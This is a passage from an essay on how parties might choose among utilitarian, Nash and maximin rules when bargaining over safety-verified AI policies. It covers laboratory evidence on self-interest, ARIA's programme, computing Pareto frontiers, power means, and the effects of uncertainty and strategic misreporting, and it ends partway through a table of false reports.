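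Referendums are harder to interpret because a vote total doesn't show why people voted that way. In the 2011 British referendum on the alternative vote, the Liberal Democrats expected to gain from the change and campaigned for it, while the Conservatives expected to lose and campaigned against it. Labour was divided. In British Columbia in 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the assembly's proposal, but the province required 60%. Partisan considerations do not seem to have decided the Canadian votes.

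### Choosing a voting rule in the laboratory

Unlike a survey researcher, an experimenter can control what people know about their own position. Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, ran 12 sessions in Britain and France with 21 people in each. Every participant had a position on a scale from 0 to 20, and five candidates stood at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Participants earned 9 points minus their distance from the winner, with a minimum of zero. Seventeen of the 21 earned something if the centrist won, but only nine did if an extreme candidate won.

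Each group first held four elections under plurality voting and four under approval voting. The participants then saw how often each candidate had won under each rule and chose a rule for two further elections. They chose once knowing their position and once before learning it. For each election, the researchers picked one person at random and used the rule that person had chosen, so nobody had a reason to misreport their preference. A participant who didn't know their position could expect the same earnings from either rule.

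Participants also answered survey questions about equality in society. In sessions where approval voting had spread earnings more evenly than plurality, people with egalitarian views were more likely to choose approval voting, while people with less egalitarian views tended to choose plurality. This link appeared whether or not people knew their positions, but it did not appear in sessions where the two rules had led to similar results.

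The last result suggests that egalitarians liked approval voting for its effects and had no particular attachment to the procedure. Their preferences were based on outcomes but were not selfish. However, there were only 12 sessions, and the comparison between rules that differed and rules that didn't was made between sessions. The participants were also disproportionately students.

Other experiments let people choose how many votes a proposal needs. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, by Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues, participants knew how gains and losses would be distributed but not yet what their own would be. On average, they adjusted the voting rule to how lopsided the distribution was. For example, a higher threshold would protect a few people who might lose heavily while most gained a little. Buchanan and Tullock expected this behaviour from people choosing a constitution.

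If people know their own gains and losses and are purely selfish, they should split over the threshold the same way they split over the proposal. Engelmann and Grüner tested this situation and found that, when gains and losses were asymmetric, groups allowed to choose their rule did better than groups that had to use simple majority. They explain that voting on the rule first can raise the group's total payoff if some members are not completely selfish. Such a member might support a higher threshold to protect someone else from a large loss.

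*Choosing the rules* (2020) examines which voting systems people prefer for an assembly where each representative speaks for a group, a question close to the European one. Bol and colleagues report that many participants chose a rule knowing that it would not maximise their own payoff. They also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people behind a veil of ignorance were no more likely to choose the fairest rule. The laboratory evidence for impartial choice is therefore mixed, even where the design removes or weakens the motive to be partial.

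### People with no stake

These experiments compare voting rules, but A, B and C are choosing among sums, products and minimums. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans to judge between sums and products in cases that did not affect them. Participants imagined that a health department wanted their view on three proposals, each of which would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. The benefits were lower costs, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives. In one example, the proposals would reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

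| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

When the two rules led to different proposals, participants mostly chose the Nash proposal. Those who saw charts chose it in 67% to 76% of their answers, depending on the type of chart, and chose the utilitarian proposal in 11% to 18%. Those who saw only the numbers chose the Nash proposal 54% of the time and the utilitarian one 17% of the time.

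People without charts may have found the task difficult. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of their answers agreed with it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, 64% to 76% of answers agreed. One type of chart showed sums as areas and another showed products as volumes, but participants favoured the Nash proposal whichever type they saw.

Two features of the design may have favored the Nash rule. Participants had to choose the "best compromise", a phrase that may discourage leaving a group with almost nothing. The main set of cases used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101, so a single 1 drastically reduces a product. In the example, maximin selects the same proposal as the Nash rule. But Moore and colleagues also compared the two rules where they differed, and participants still strongly preferred the Nash choice. This fits earlier experiments they cite,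 in which people preferred a larger total to the best possible minimum.

The sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 possible cases in the main set. They disagreed in about 17% of cases when amounts were drawn at random between 1 and 101, and in between 0.7% and 15% of cases in three existing collections of moral judgments. Parties who have computed the results may therefore find that they have no reason to argue over which rule to use. In the first table the rules do disagree, and B could cite this experiment in favour of P2.

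### When the veil is lifted

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose a principle and later gave them a reason to abandon it. Their five online studies recruited 2,508 people, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density with an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, although in four of the studies participants believed they were human.

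Participants chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people whose fields were already dense, or help those who were worst off. The first principle resembles the utilitarian rule and the second resembles maximin. No option was equivalent to the Nash rule. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst-off. In the first study, their odds of choosing it were about nine times those of people who knew their field, but the analysis included 209 people, so the estimate is very uncertain. Two larger studies, one of them a real-time game, found odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50% chance of choosing the principle to about 72%.

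The fifth study labelled the principles only "A" and "B" and showed their results in bar charts. In this study, the veil had no statistically detectable effect on people's choices. The study was small, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed, but the result suggests that people respond to the wording of a principle as well as to the numbers it produces.

Participants' explanations suggest that fairness influenced their choices. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a standard statistical measure, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons. When the researchers told participants that the other players were bots, those behind the veil still favoured the worst-off more often, even though nobody else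 could benefit.

After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative participants are those whose principle had helped them in the first round but would now exclude them from help. The table shows how many of these participants in the second study kept their principle.

| Principle chosen first | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
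|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

In three of the four groups, about 70% of people dropped their principle once it no longer benefited them. Most people in the remaining group, who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off, kept theirs. The first and third studies also found that people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep a principle that now worked against them. The fourth and fifth found no significant difference.

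The veil may have made people more principled, but the groups also differed in who was in them. Someone who knew they had a poor field and chose to help the worst-off may have been thinking only of the bonus, while someone who made the same choice behind the veil was more likely to care about the worst-off already. The new round was also hypothetical, so participants lost no money by keeping the principle, and even the real harvest was worth a bonus of at most £1.50.

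### How much is interest and how much is principle

No study gives an overall percentage of people who choose rules out of self-interest, and the figures above measure different things. In the French experiment, having a favoured candidate moved about one person in five towards the existing system, roughly twice the effect of ideology. In Weidinger and colleagues' second study, about seven in ten people who had chosen a principle knowing it would help them gave it up when it would have hurt them. This is the most direct estimate of how often stated principles follow self-interest, but it comes from a game with small rewards.

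How much self-interest matters seems to depend mainly on the size of the stakes and how clearly people can foresee the results. Voters with little at stake and a poor idea of what a new system would do chose largely for other reasons. Governments negotiating over votes in the Council had much more at stake and knew the weights exactly. With few exceptions, each defended the formula that suited it best among those still available, usually with a principle to support it.

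A, B and C are in a position more like the governments'. They know exactly what each rule would select, and A in particular has a lot at stake. Some parties may still care how the others fare, as the egalitarians in the laboratory did. Such concern can reduce conflict over rules, but only by first reducing conflict over outcomes.

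## Computing the Pareto frontier of verified policies

A, B and C started with a finished table. For a real AI system, somebody would have to find the policies, check that each one is safe, and work out what each is worth to every party. Exact methods for this exist for small mathematical models. For larger systems, researchers can approximate the table, but with weaker guarantees.

### Proposals for bargaining over safe policies

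In its October 2024 call for bargaining solutions, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It suggested exploring the Pareto frontier using "offline multi-objective RL" and then finding a policy that implements the bargaining solution. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and offline RL uses recorded data so that the system doesn't have to try out actions in the world. ARIA also suggested combining specifications of what a system must achieve and avoid into a single score for its whole course of behaviour.

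In the original thesis of ARIA's programme, a machine-learning team would train policies and compute their safety guarantees. The bargaining solutions would use these guarantees to help with what the thesis calls "multi-objective certifiable ML", meaning machine learning that serves several goals at once and comes with proofs.

ARIA funded six teams. One, led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick, aims to find out which risks and safety conditions people consider acceptable and to combine their answers using social choice theory.

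In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to. Each person gives every option a utility and says which options are acceptable. Their methods return a set of permitted options, which may be empty. They give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

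To protect minorities, they adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, in which a coalition's power to block options grows with its size. A coalition can block an option if none of its members accept it and they all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. A single voter out of three must prefer more than two thirds of the options. C prefers two of the three policies to P1, which is exactly two thirds, so C can't block P1 alone.

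The fourth policy mentioned earlier, worth (5, 4, 2), is worse than P2 for everyone, but adding it gives A and C vetoes they didn't have before. C can block P1 because it prefers the other three policies, and A can block P3 for the same reason. All three parties can together block the new policy, since they all prefer P2, so only P2 is left. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some control over the result, even by adding a policy that nobody should choose.

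Dong and colleagues recommend a variant in which a minority's blocking power depends on how many voters accept the option. They tested their methods on five datasets that include elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions. Methods that lacked one of the three protections in theory also violated it in the data. All these methods only narrow the choice, leaving the final selection to a later stage. If A, B and C accept all three of the original policies, they still need an aggregation rule.

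ARIA also supported *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), a paper on lotteries that everyone accepts. Lotteries can help when no single policy is acceptable to all. Suppose A insists on an expected utility of at least 7 and C on at least 2.5. None of the three policies meets both demands. A lottery with a one-in-four chance of P1 and a three-in-four chance of P2 gives A 7, B 4.75 and C 2.5.

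### From a model to achievable points

Multi-objective model checking can compute the parties' utilities and prove a policy safe in the same analysis. It starts from a Markov decision process, which lists a system's possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. Every action also has a reward for each party. A policy determines the action in each state, perhaps at random with fixed probabilities. Model checking covers every possible run of the model, whereas testing covers only a sample.

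Suppose A, B and C share a data centre that runs for ten hours a day. Each hour it follows a fast, mixed or steady schedule, with these rewards and risks:

| Schedule | A | B | C | Chance of a security breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05% |
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

We assume that a breach doesn't stop the day's work, so ten fast hours give the parties 10, 4 and 1, which is P1. Ten mixed hours give P2, and ten steady hours give P3. The centre can also switch during the day. For example, five fast hours followed by five steady ones give (7, 4, 2.5). Like lotteries, these additional policies don't change what the three rules select.

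A party's expected utility depends only on how many hours the centre spends on each schedule. In a larger model, it depends on the expected number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. These numbers have to balance, because the system can leave a state only as often as it enters it or starts there. Each party's expected utility is a weighted sum of these numbers, and so is the probability of a breach if the model records whether one has already happened.

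Kousha Etessami and colleagues used this fact to turn questions about several objectives into linear programs, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. A point is achievable if some policy gives every party at least the utility the point lists for that party. For example, P2 keeps the risk of a breach below 1% and gives the parties at least 6, 5 and 3, so (6, 5, 3) is achievable under that risk limit. No policy achieves (7, 5, 3) under the same limit. When a point is achievable, the linear program's solution also describes a policy that achieves it.

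Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result about aligning AI models with many people's preferences. In their setting, maximising social welfare is a linear optimisation problem over a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, which they call the impact space. They add that this space makes it easy to build in social objectives other than the utilitarian one.

The safety specification is another constraint in the linear program. Ten fast hours have a breach risk of just under 1%, and ten mixed hours just under 0.5%. If the parties lower the limit from 1% to 0.5%, P1 no longer meets it and the utilitarian rule selects P2 instead. A therefore has a reason to favour the looser limit even if it dislikes breaches as much as the others do.

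### Closing in on the frontier

Finding the whole frontier by checking one point at a time would be slow. Vojtěch Forejt, Marta Kwiatkowska and David Parker developed a method that finds the policy with the largest weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Fixing the weights combines the parties' rewards into a single reward, so standard algorithms for one objective can find the best policy.

Each answer identifies an achievable policy, and mixtures of it with policies already found are also achievable. Together they form an inner approximation of the achievable set. The policy's score is also an upper limit for every other policy under the same weights, and all such limits together form an outer approximation. The frontier lies between the two approximations.

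| Query | Weights on A, B and C | Best policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | P1 | 15 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 5 | P3 | 28 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | P2 | 17 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | P1 and P2 tie | 19 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 3 | P2 and P3 tie | 20 |

After two queries, the solver has found P1 and P3. A policy worth (8, 4, 3) might still exist, because it would score 15 on the first query and 27 on the second, within both limits. For the third query, the solver picks weights that make P1 and P3 tie at 16. If no policy scored more than 16, every mixture of the two would be on the frontier. But the solver finds a new policy, P2, which scores 17. Since 17 is the highest score under these weights, no policy can be worth (8, 4, 3), which would score 18.

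The last two queries repeat this step for P1 and P2 and for P2 and P3. Neither finds anything better, so every mixture within either pair is on the frontier. Gaps remain elsewhere. For example, (11, 2, 1) is within all five limits, and it takes a query with all the weight on A to show that no policy gives A more than 10. The solver can continue until the two approximations meet or stop when the gap between them is small enough.

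Weighted sums can miss policies on the frontier if the parties refuse lotteries and can't switch schedules during the day. Suppose P2 were worth (6, 4, 2.9). It would be on the frontier, because neither P1 nor P3 would be at least as good for everyone. But a lottery that picks P1 with probability 1/3 and P3 with probability 2/3 is worth (6, 4, 3). For any positive weights, P1 or P3 would therefore score higher than P2, so no weighted-sum query would find P2. The Nash rule would still select it, since its product is 69.6, against 40 for P1 and 64 for P3. Parties who rule out mixtures need to search the individual policies, which is usually a much harder computation.

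The size of the model is a more serious obstacle. The linear program has a variable for every action in every state, and the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system. A data centre with 20 servers, each of which can be idle, busy or broken, has about 3.5 billion states. Engineers therefore have to simplify the system before checking it, and the proof applies to the simplified model.

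### Learning policies instead

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains policies on simulated or recorded experience and estimates each party's reward from the results. It can handle larger problems than model checking because it doesn't list every state, but the utilities it produces are estimates.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, point out that the Pareto frontier is typically large, takes a lot of computation to find, and is hard to use because it gives decision-makers no way to weigh one party's loss against another's gain. They instead compute a portfolio, a short list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every aggregation rule in a family, and test the method on three problems.

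| Problem | Whose interests conflict | Policies in the largest portfolio | Searches for a best policy | Worst score, as a share of the best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi choosing which passengers to serve | 4 routes | 10 | 144 | 99% |
| Sending aid after a disaster | 12 groups of neighbourhoods | 5 | 62 | 100% |
| Health workers choosing which mothers to call | Age, education and other groups | 7 | 69 | 100% |

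The health problem came from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends mothers weekly recorded messages and can make only a limited number of personal calls. The other two were synthetic. All three problems are small compared with a general-purpose AI system, but twelve groups of neighbourhoods is more parties than most negotiations have.

Kim and colleagues' percentages compare portfolios only with a finite pool of policies that they had already trained. A score of 100% means that no policy in the pool does noticeably better, although a better one might exist outside it. Their guarantee also assumes that each search finds the best policy. In the taxi problem, an eight-policy portfolio designed to reach 90% reached only 87%, which they attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exactly optimal policies.

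Researchers are also adapting methods from single-objective learning, where the algorithms are more mature. Ropke (2026), for example, shows how to convert games in which players have several objectives into single-objective games.

Learning and proof can be combined. The original thesis of ARIA's programme describes "shielding", in which a verifier rejects unsafe actions during training so that the system never considers them. It also proposes a backup policy with stronger guarantees, which takes over when the main policy fails verification. These methods could give A, B and C a proof that each policy meets the safety specification, but they would still depend on simulations for the 10, the 4 and the 1.

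### One dial for three rules

The family of rules that Kim and colleagues use is the power mean. For n parties with positive utilities x₁ to xₙ, it is

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

Lowering the exponent p gives more influence to whoever has least. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same way as the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest utility. The utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules are therefore three cases of the same formula, provided that we measure utilities from the disagreement point.

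| p | P1 | P2 | P3 | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | **5.00** | 4.67 | 4.00 | P1 |
| 0.5 | 4.22 | **4.58** | 4.00 | P2 |
| 0 (Nash) | 3.42 | **4.48** | 4.00 | P2 |
| −1 | 2.22 | **4.29** | 4.00 | P2 |
| −5 | 1.25 | 3.66 | **4.00** | P3 |
| Minus infinity (maximin) | 1.00 | 3.00 | **4.00** | P3 |

The selected policy changes from P1 to P2 when p falls below about 0.75, and from P2 to P3 when p falls below about −2.5. Parties that know the table are therefore choosing who benefits when they choose p. A wants p above 0.75, B wants it between −2.5 and 0.75, and C wants it below −2.5.

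B is the median voter. If p is in B's range, only A gains from raising it past 0.75 and only C gains from lowering it past −2.5, so a majority would reject either change. B might recommend p = 0 because there are good arguments for the Nash rule, but it would be equally happy with 0.5 or −1.

Kim and colleagues note that power means are the only welfare functions that satisfy several standard axioms, including monotonicity, symmetry (treating the parties alike) and independence of scale (changing everyone's unit by the same factor makes no difference). These axioms don't determine p. Changing only one party's unit can still change which policy wins at a given p, as the multipliers on C's utilities did earlier.

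A short portfolio can also leave out the policy that one party wants most. Kim and colleagues' main algorithm takes a target, such as 90%, and looks for a set of policies so that, at every p, at least one of them reaches that share of the best possible score. On the table for A, B and C, it starts at a p of about −10. With three parties, the power mean there is so close to the minimum that the best policy also meets the target at every lower p. This policy is P3, which stays above 90% of the best score at least until p reaches about −0.4. The algorithm then adds P2, the best policy at that p. P2 scores at least 93% of the best from there to p = 1, so the algorithm stops with only P3 and P2.

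The portfolio contains P3 and P2, but not P1. The guarantee holds, since P2's average of 4.67 is 93% of P1's 5. Omitting P1 lowers the best available total welfare by 7%, but it lowers A's best possible result by 40%, from 10 to 6, so A would have good reason to ask for a stricter target. With a target above 93%, the portfolio would have to include P1.

The parties can also disagree about when to apply the power mean. One method applies it to each party's expected total. Another applies it to the result of each run and then averages the scores. Suppose a policy gives one of two parties 8 and the other 2, choosing at random each run who gets which. Under maximin, this policy scores 5 by the first method, because each party expects 5, and 2 by the second. A policy that always gives both parties 4 scores 4 either way, so it wins only under the second method. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring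 each run when a single run matters most, and scoring expected totals when the system will run many times and the rewards add up.

A developer who trains a system with a fixed p makes these choices for everyone. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a social choice function, which takes people's stated preferences and selects an outcome. Many current systems take no such input, and the paper suggests this may be an even more extreme form of dictatorship than following one person's wishes.

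### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has dropped the part of its programme that was to supply certified policies for bargaining, for which it had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit machine-learning organisation. Dalrymple, who was then directing the programme, stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the team would have developed would soon appear anyway. He had already considered it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

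ARIA's revised thesis moved the £18 million to verification tools. The agency's current plans, according to its programme page, include £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. Earlier projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end. The team on one of them interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. A supply chain has many parties with different interests, so models like these could be a natural place to compute a Pareto frontier.

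The programme's revised thesis still asks for bargaining solutions, including for cases where information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is incomplete. ARIA also funds related work on verification, including a project led by Radu Calinescu at the University of York on modelling, verifying and synthesising systems that behave randomly. But the programme no longer has a dedicated machine-learning team to train the certified policies that a bargaining solution, from Brill's team or another, would choose among. It will have to rely on general-purpose AI models and the new verification tools instead.

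## What remains uncertain once the frontier is known

Suppose that A, B and C get their table after all. A solver has found P1, P2 and P3, a verifier has certified them, and everyone has read the results. It then looks as if no veil remains:

1. The parties know which policy each rule selects.
2. Each party knows what each of those policies is worth to it.
3. The rule they are choosing will apply to this decision and no other.
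4. Each party therefore knows which rule favours it.

A party needs very little information to reach this conclusion. C can rank the rules from three numbers in its own column if someone tells it which policy each rule selects. It doesn't have to see A's column or understand the world model.

The argument holds for the first table, where the numbers are exact by assumption. In practice, the numbers would be estimates, and any of the premises could fail. A failure creates a veil only if it hides a party's position, so that the party can't tell which rule to support. Many kinds of uncertainty affect how much a party expects to gain without changing which rule it supports.

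### When a certificate gives a range

Since proofs hold only relative to a world model, a careful verifier might give C a range for each payoff instead of a single number:

| Rule | Lowest | Midpoint | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Nash | 2 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| Maximin | 3.5 | 3.85 | 4.2 |

C can be sure that the utilitarian rule is its worst option, because the most it could get under that rule is less than the least it could get under either of the others. It can't be sure whether the Nash rule or maximin would be better for it. If every value in a range is equally likely and the two payoffs are independent, the Nash rule is better for C about 26% of the time.

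C still has good reason to support maximin, which has the higher midpoint and the higher minimum. C could lose at most 1 point by choosing maximin, if the Nash rule would have given it 4.5 and maximin gives it 3.5, but it could lose 2.2 points by choosing the Nash rule. The Nash rule has only a higher maximum in its favour. If C judged each rule by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, it would prefer the Nash rule only if it put more than five sixths of the weight on the best case.

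C would be neutral if it expected the same payoff from both rules, such as 3.85. An estimate of 3.85 for the Nash rule would be about three quarters of the way up the range, and nothing in the certificate supports that estimate. C's uncertainty also differs from that of a chooser behind Harsanyi's veil, who might be any of the three parties, because C knows which party it is and has an imprecise estimate of its own payoff.

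### Errors in the world model

The rules select policies using the modelled numbers, so an error in the model changes what the selected policies turn out to be worth but not which ones are selected. Suppose the model has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and that after a failure each party's payoff doesn't depend on the policy. Every difference in expected payoff between the rules then shrinks by a tenth. A expects to gain 3.6 points instead of 4 from replacing the Nash rule with the utilitarian one, and still ranks the rules in the same order.

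Errors can also differ from policy to policy. According to *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), researchers can already learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, the error from simplifying the real system. If any payoff might be wrong by up to 0.75 in either direction, a party can be sure which of two policies it prefers only if its payoffs from them differ by more than 1.5 points in the table. A is then sure of its whole ranking. C is sure that the utilitarian rule is worst but not sure which of the others is best. B, whose payoffs differ by only a point, isn't sure of any of its preferences. This uncertainty affects the party with the least at stake first, so it does little to soften A's position.

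A large enough error in one policy's predicted results could make even A's position unclear. P1 might push the system into conditions that nobody has tested well. If a failure there would leave A with nothing, A should still prefer P1 to P2 unless it thinks the chance of failure is above 40%.

Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction doesn't show that a model is safe. Errors in observation, memory, evaluation or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. Parties therefore can't assume that a model's mistakes affect every policy equally.

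The parties can often reduce this uncertainty, however, by testing the premises behind their predictions. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that learns the rules of an unfamiliar environment by interacting with it and writes them in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Further interaction tests the premises behind the proofs, and when a prediction fails, researchers can trace the failure to a particular assumption. They have demonstrated this only in puzzle-like environments with immediate feedback, so a data centre would be much harder. Still, where the parties' uncertainty comes from untested premises, it lasts only until one of them runs the tests.

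### Utilities that are wrong or will change

The solver may have recorded the parties' preferences badly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses how much welfare can be lost when developers optimise a policy using sparse feedback about what people want. Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that if their list of features omits something people care about, their guarantees apply only to an approximation.

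Suppose the solver recorded P3 as worth 4 to C when it is really worth 2. Maximin still selects P3, but C knows it prefers P2, so it supports the Nash rule. The error hides C's position from the solver and from A and B, who expect C to support maximin. C itself would be unaware of its position only if it didn't know its own preferences, which is plausible when the policies are unlike anything it has experienced. Even then, its uncertainty would have to be balanced, as with the ranges.

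Preferences may also change, and the earlier calculation for a party unsure of its place applies here. If C has a one-in-three chance of coming to value the policies as A does now, and otherwise keeps its current preferences, it is neutral. Smaller changes, such as C coming to care half as much about everything, don't change its ranking of the three selected policies.

### Later tasks

Uncertainty about later tasks can keep a party from knowing its position, but only if the table leaves those tasks out. A policy is a full plan of action, so the utilities in the table may already average over everything the modellers expect the system to do. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, a person's welfare is an average over the queries the model will receive after release. They assume that developers know or can approximate the mix of queries, but acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.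 Someone who gains on medical questions and loses on legal ones can't work out their position without knowing roughly how many of each will arrive.

If the parties will also use the same rule on new tasks with new frontiers, the known frontier covers only the first decision, and they are back in the situation that Buchanan and Tullock described. When places were drawn fairly each time, seven later decisions were enough for all three parties to favor the utilitarian rule.

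### Parties missing from the table

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of developers who train a system on the pooled judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors. The system follows an implicit aggregation rule that covers only the contractors, so its results may not reflect society's preferences.

Suppose a fourth party, D, also depends on the data centre.

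| Policy | A | B | C | D | Sum | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 200 | 1 |
| P2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 24 | **900** | 3 |
| P3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 | **25** | 832 | **4** |

With D included, the utilitarian rule selects P3 instead of P1, and the other two rules select the same policies as before. A now does best under the Nash rule, and C ranks the utilitarian rule joint first instead of last.

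If D is never included in the calculation, its absence creates no uncertainty for A, B and C. If they expect somebody to join later and can't guess that party's preferences, none of them can be sure which rule to support, because one newcomer with a lot at stake can reverse their rankings. If they know who D is, whether to admit D becomes another dispute over outcomes. Under the utilitarian rule, A would lose 6 points and C would gain 3 if D were admitted.

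### Groups whose members fare differently

A party to the negotiation may be a company, a union or a country, and its column may be an average. Suppose C has 100 members who fare as follows:

| Members | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 4 |

C's average is the same as in the first table, so a delegate who represents the average supports maximin. But 60 of the 100 members would do better under the Nash rule.

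If members don't know which part of the group they will be in, each expects 3 from P2 and 4 from P3, and they unanimously support the delegate. Each member is then behind a veil of ignorance, but C's delegate is no less partisan in dealing with A and B. If the members later learn where they stand, a majority may tell the delegate to switch sides.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found similarly unequal results in data on 2,387 people's preferences over AI answers. They could compute exactly which combinations of welfare were achievable. The utilitarian rule, the standard training method and a method designed to make lying pointless each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Setting a minimum for each person prevented this but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the minimum rose. A frontier drawn for whole groups would not show which members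 such a minimum would protect.

### Agreement through disagreement about facts

So far the parties have shared one world model. Parties with different beliefs can sometimes agree more easily, because each expects events to turn out in its favour. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two players who build a machine to act for both. Each player has a utility function and beliefs about what the machine will observe. Pareto-optimality is defined as usual, except that each player judges the policies by their own beliefs.

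If the machine can choose between policies at random at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities. Critch proved that the machine must then update the weights as it goes along. At any point, the weight on player j is

wⱼ × Pⱼ(what the machine has observed so far, given its actions),

where wⱼ is the player's starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that the player's beliefs gave to those observations. The machine also uses each player's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that player. Priority therefore shifts towards whoever predicted better. If the players have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal, the relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

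In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Each starts with a weight of one half, which is multiplied by the probability they gave to the color the robot sees. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. The weighted sum of their values is then 13.5 if Alice gets the whole cake, 10 if they share it equally and 1.5 if Bob gets it all, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake looks green, Bob gets it all. Each of them expects 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from sharing.

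The policy is in effect a bet between Alice and Bob. Each expects to get 27 from it, and no machine with fixed weights could give them both that expectation. But someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15, less than they would get by sharing. If Alice's beliefs are right, she gets 27 on average and Bob gets 3.

A and C could make a similar bet. Suppose they agree to run P1 if demand for computing is high next year and P3 if it is low. A is 90% sure that demand will be high, so it expects 9.4. C is 90% sure that demand will be low, so it expects 3.7. Both prefer this bet to P2, which gives A 6 and C 3. B would object because it gets 4 either way, instead of the 5 it gets from P2. P2 beat every other policy in a majority vote when the parties had the same beliefs, but it loses to this bet.

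A prefers the bet to P2 only if it thinks the chance of high demand is above one third, and C prefers it only if it thinks the chance is below one third. If they agreed on the probability, at least one of them would have no reason to prefer the bet. By their own estimates, the three parties expect 17.1 points in total, although no policy in the first table gives them more than 15. A solver that uses a single world model would leave these gains off the frontier.

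A and C accept the bet because each is confident that it will gain, not because they are behind a veil and can't tell whether they will. They still have to settle the starting weights, which Critch's theorem doesn't determine. Critch points out that a policy of serving one player and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, and that his result doesn't account for what each player could get without an agreement.

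The result also requires each player to know the other's beliefs and still not change their own. Critch calls this assumption critical. If C learned that A had better data about demand, C ought to revise its estimate, and it would withdraw from the bet if the new estimate were above one third. Critch suggests that a party in C's position might give up some of its weight in exchange for the information.

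Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply the theorem to contracts, treaties and joint ventures. They think that making the implicit bets explicit might help negotiations, provided the parties still uphold the contract once events have settled the bets. If demand turns out to be high, C gets 1 point instead of the 3.7 it expected, and a government in that position might well withdraw.

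### Working out which lie to tell

The machine in Critch's model needs information about what the players want and believe, and Critch leaves open how to get honest answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked on the result, notes that a method for learning players' goals has to encourage honesty or resist gaming. A known frontier makes gaming easier because the rules use reported utilities, and a party that can see the table can work out what to report to get a different policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about people who rate AI answers, who have reason to rate strategically once they understand how developers will combine the ratings.

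Each row below shows a single party lying about the first table while the other two are honest.

| Rule | Honest result | False report | New result | Liar's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | P1 | B: P2 is worth 7, not 5 | P2 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | P1 | C: P3 is worth 8, not 4 | P3 | 3 |
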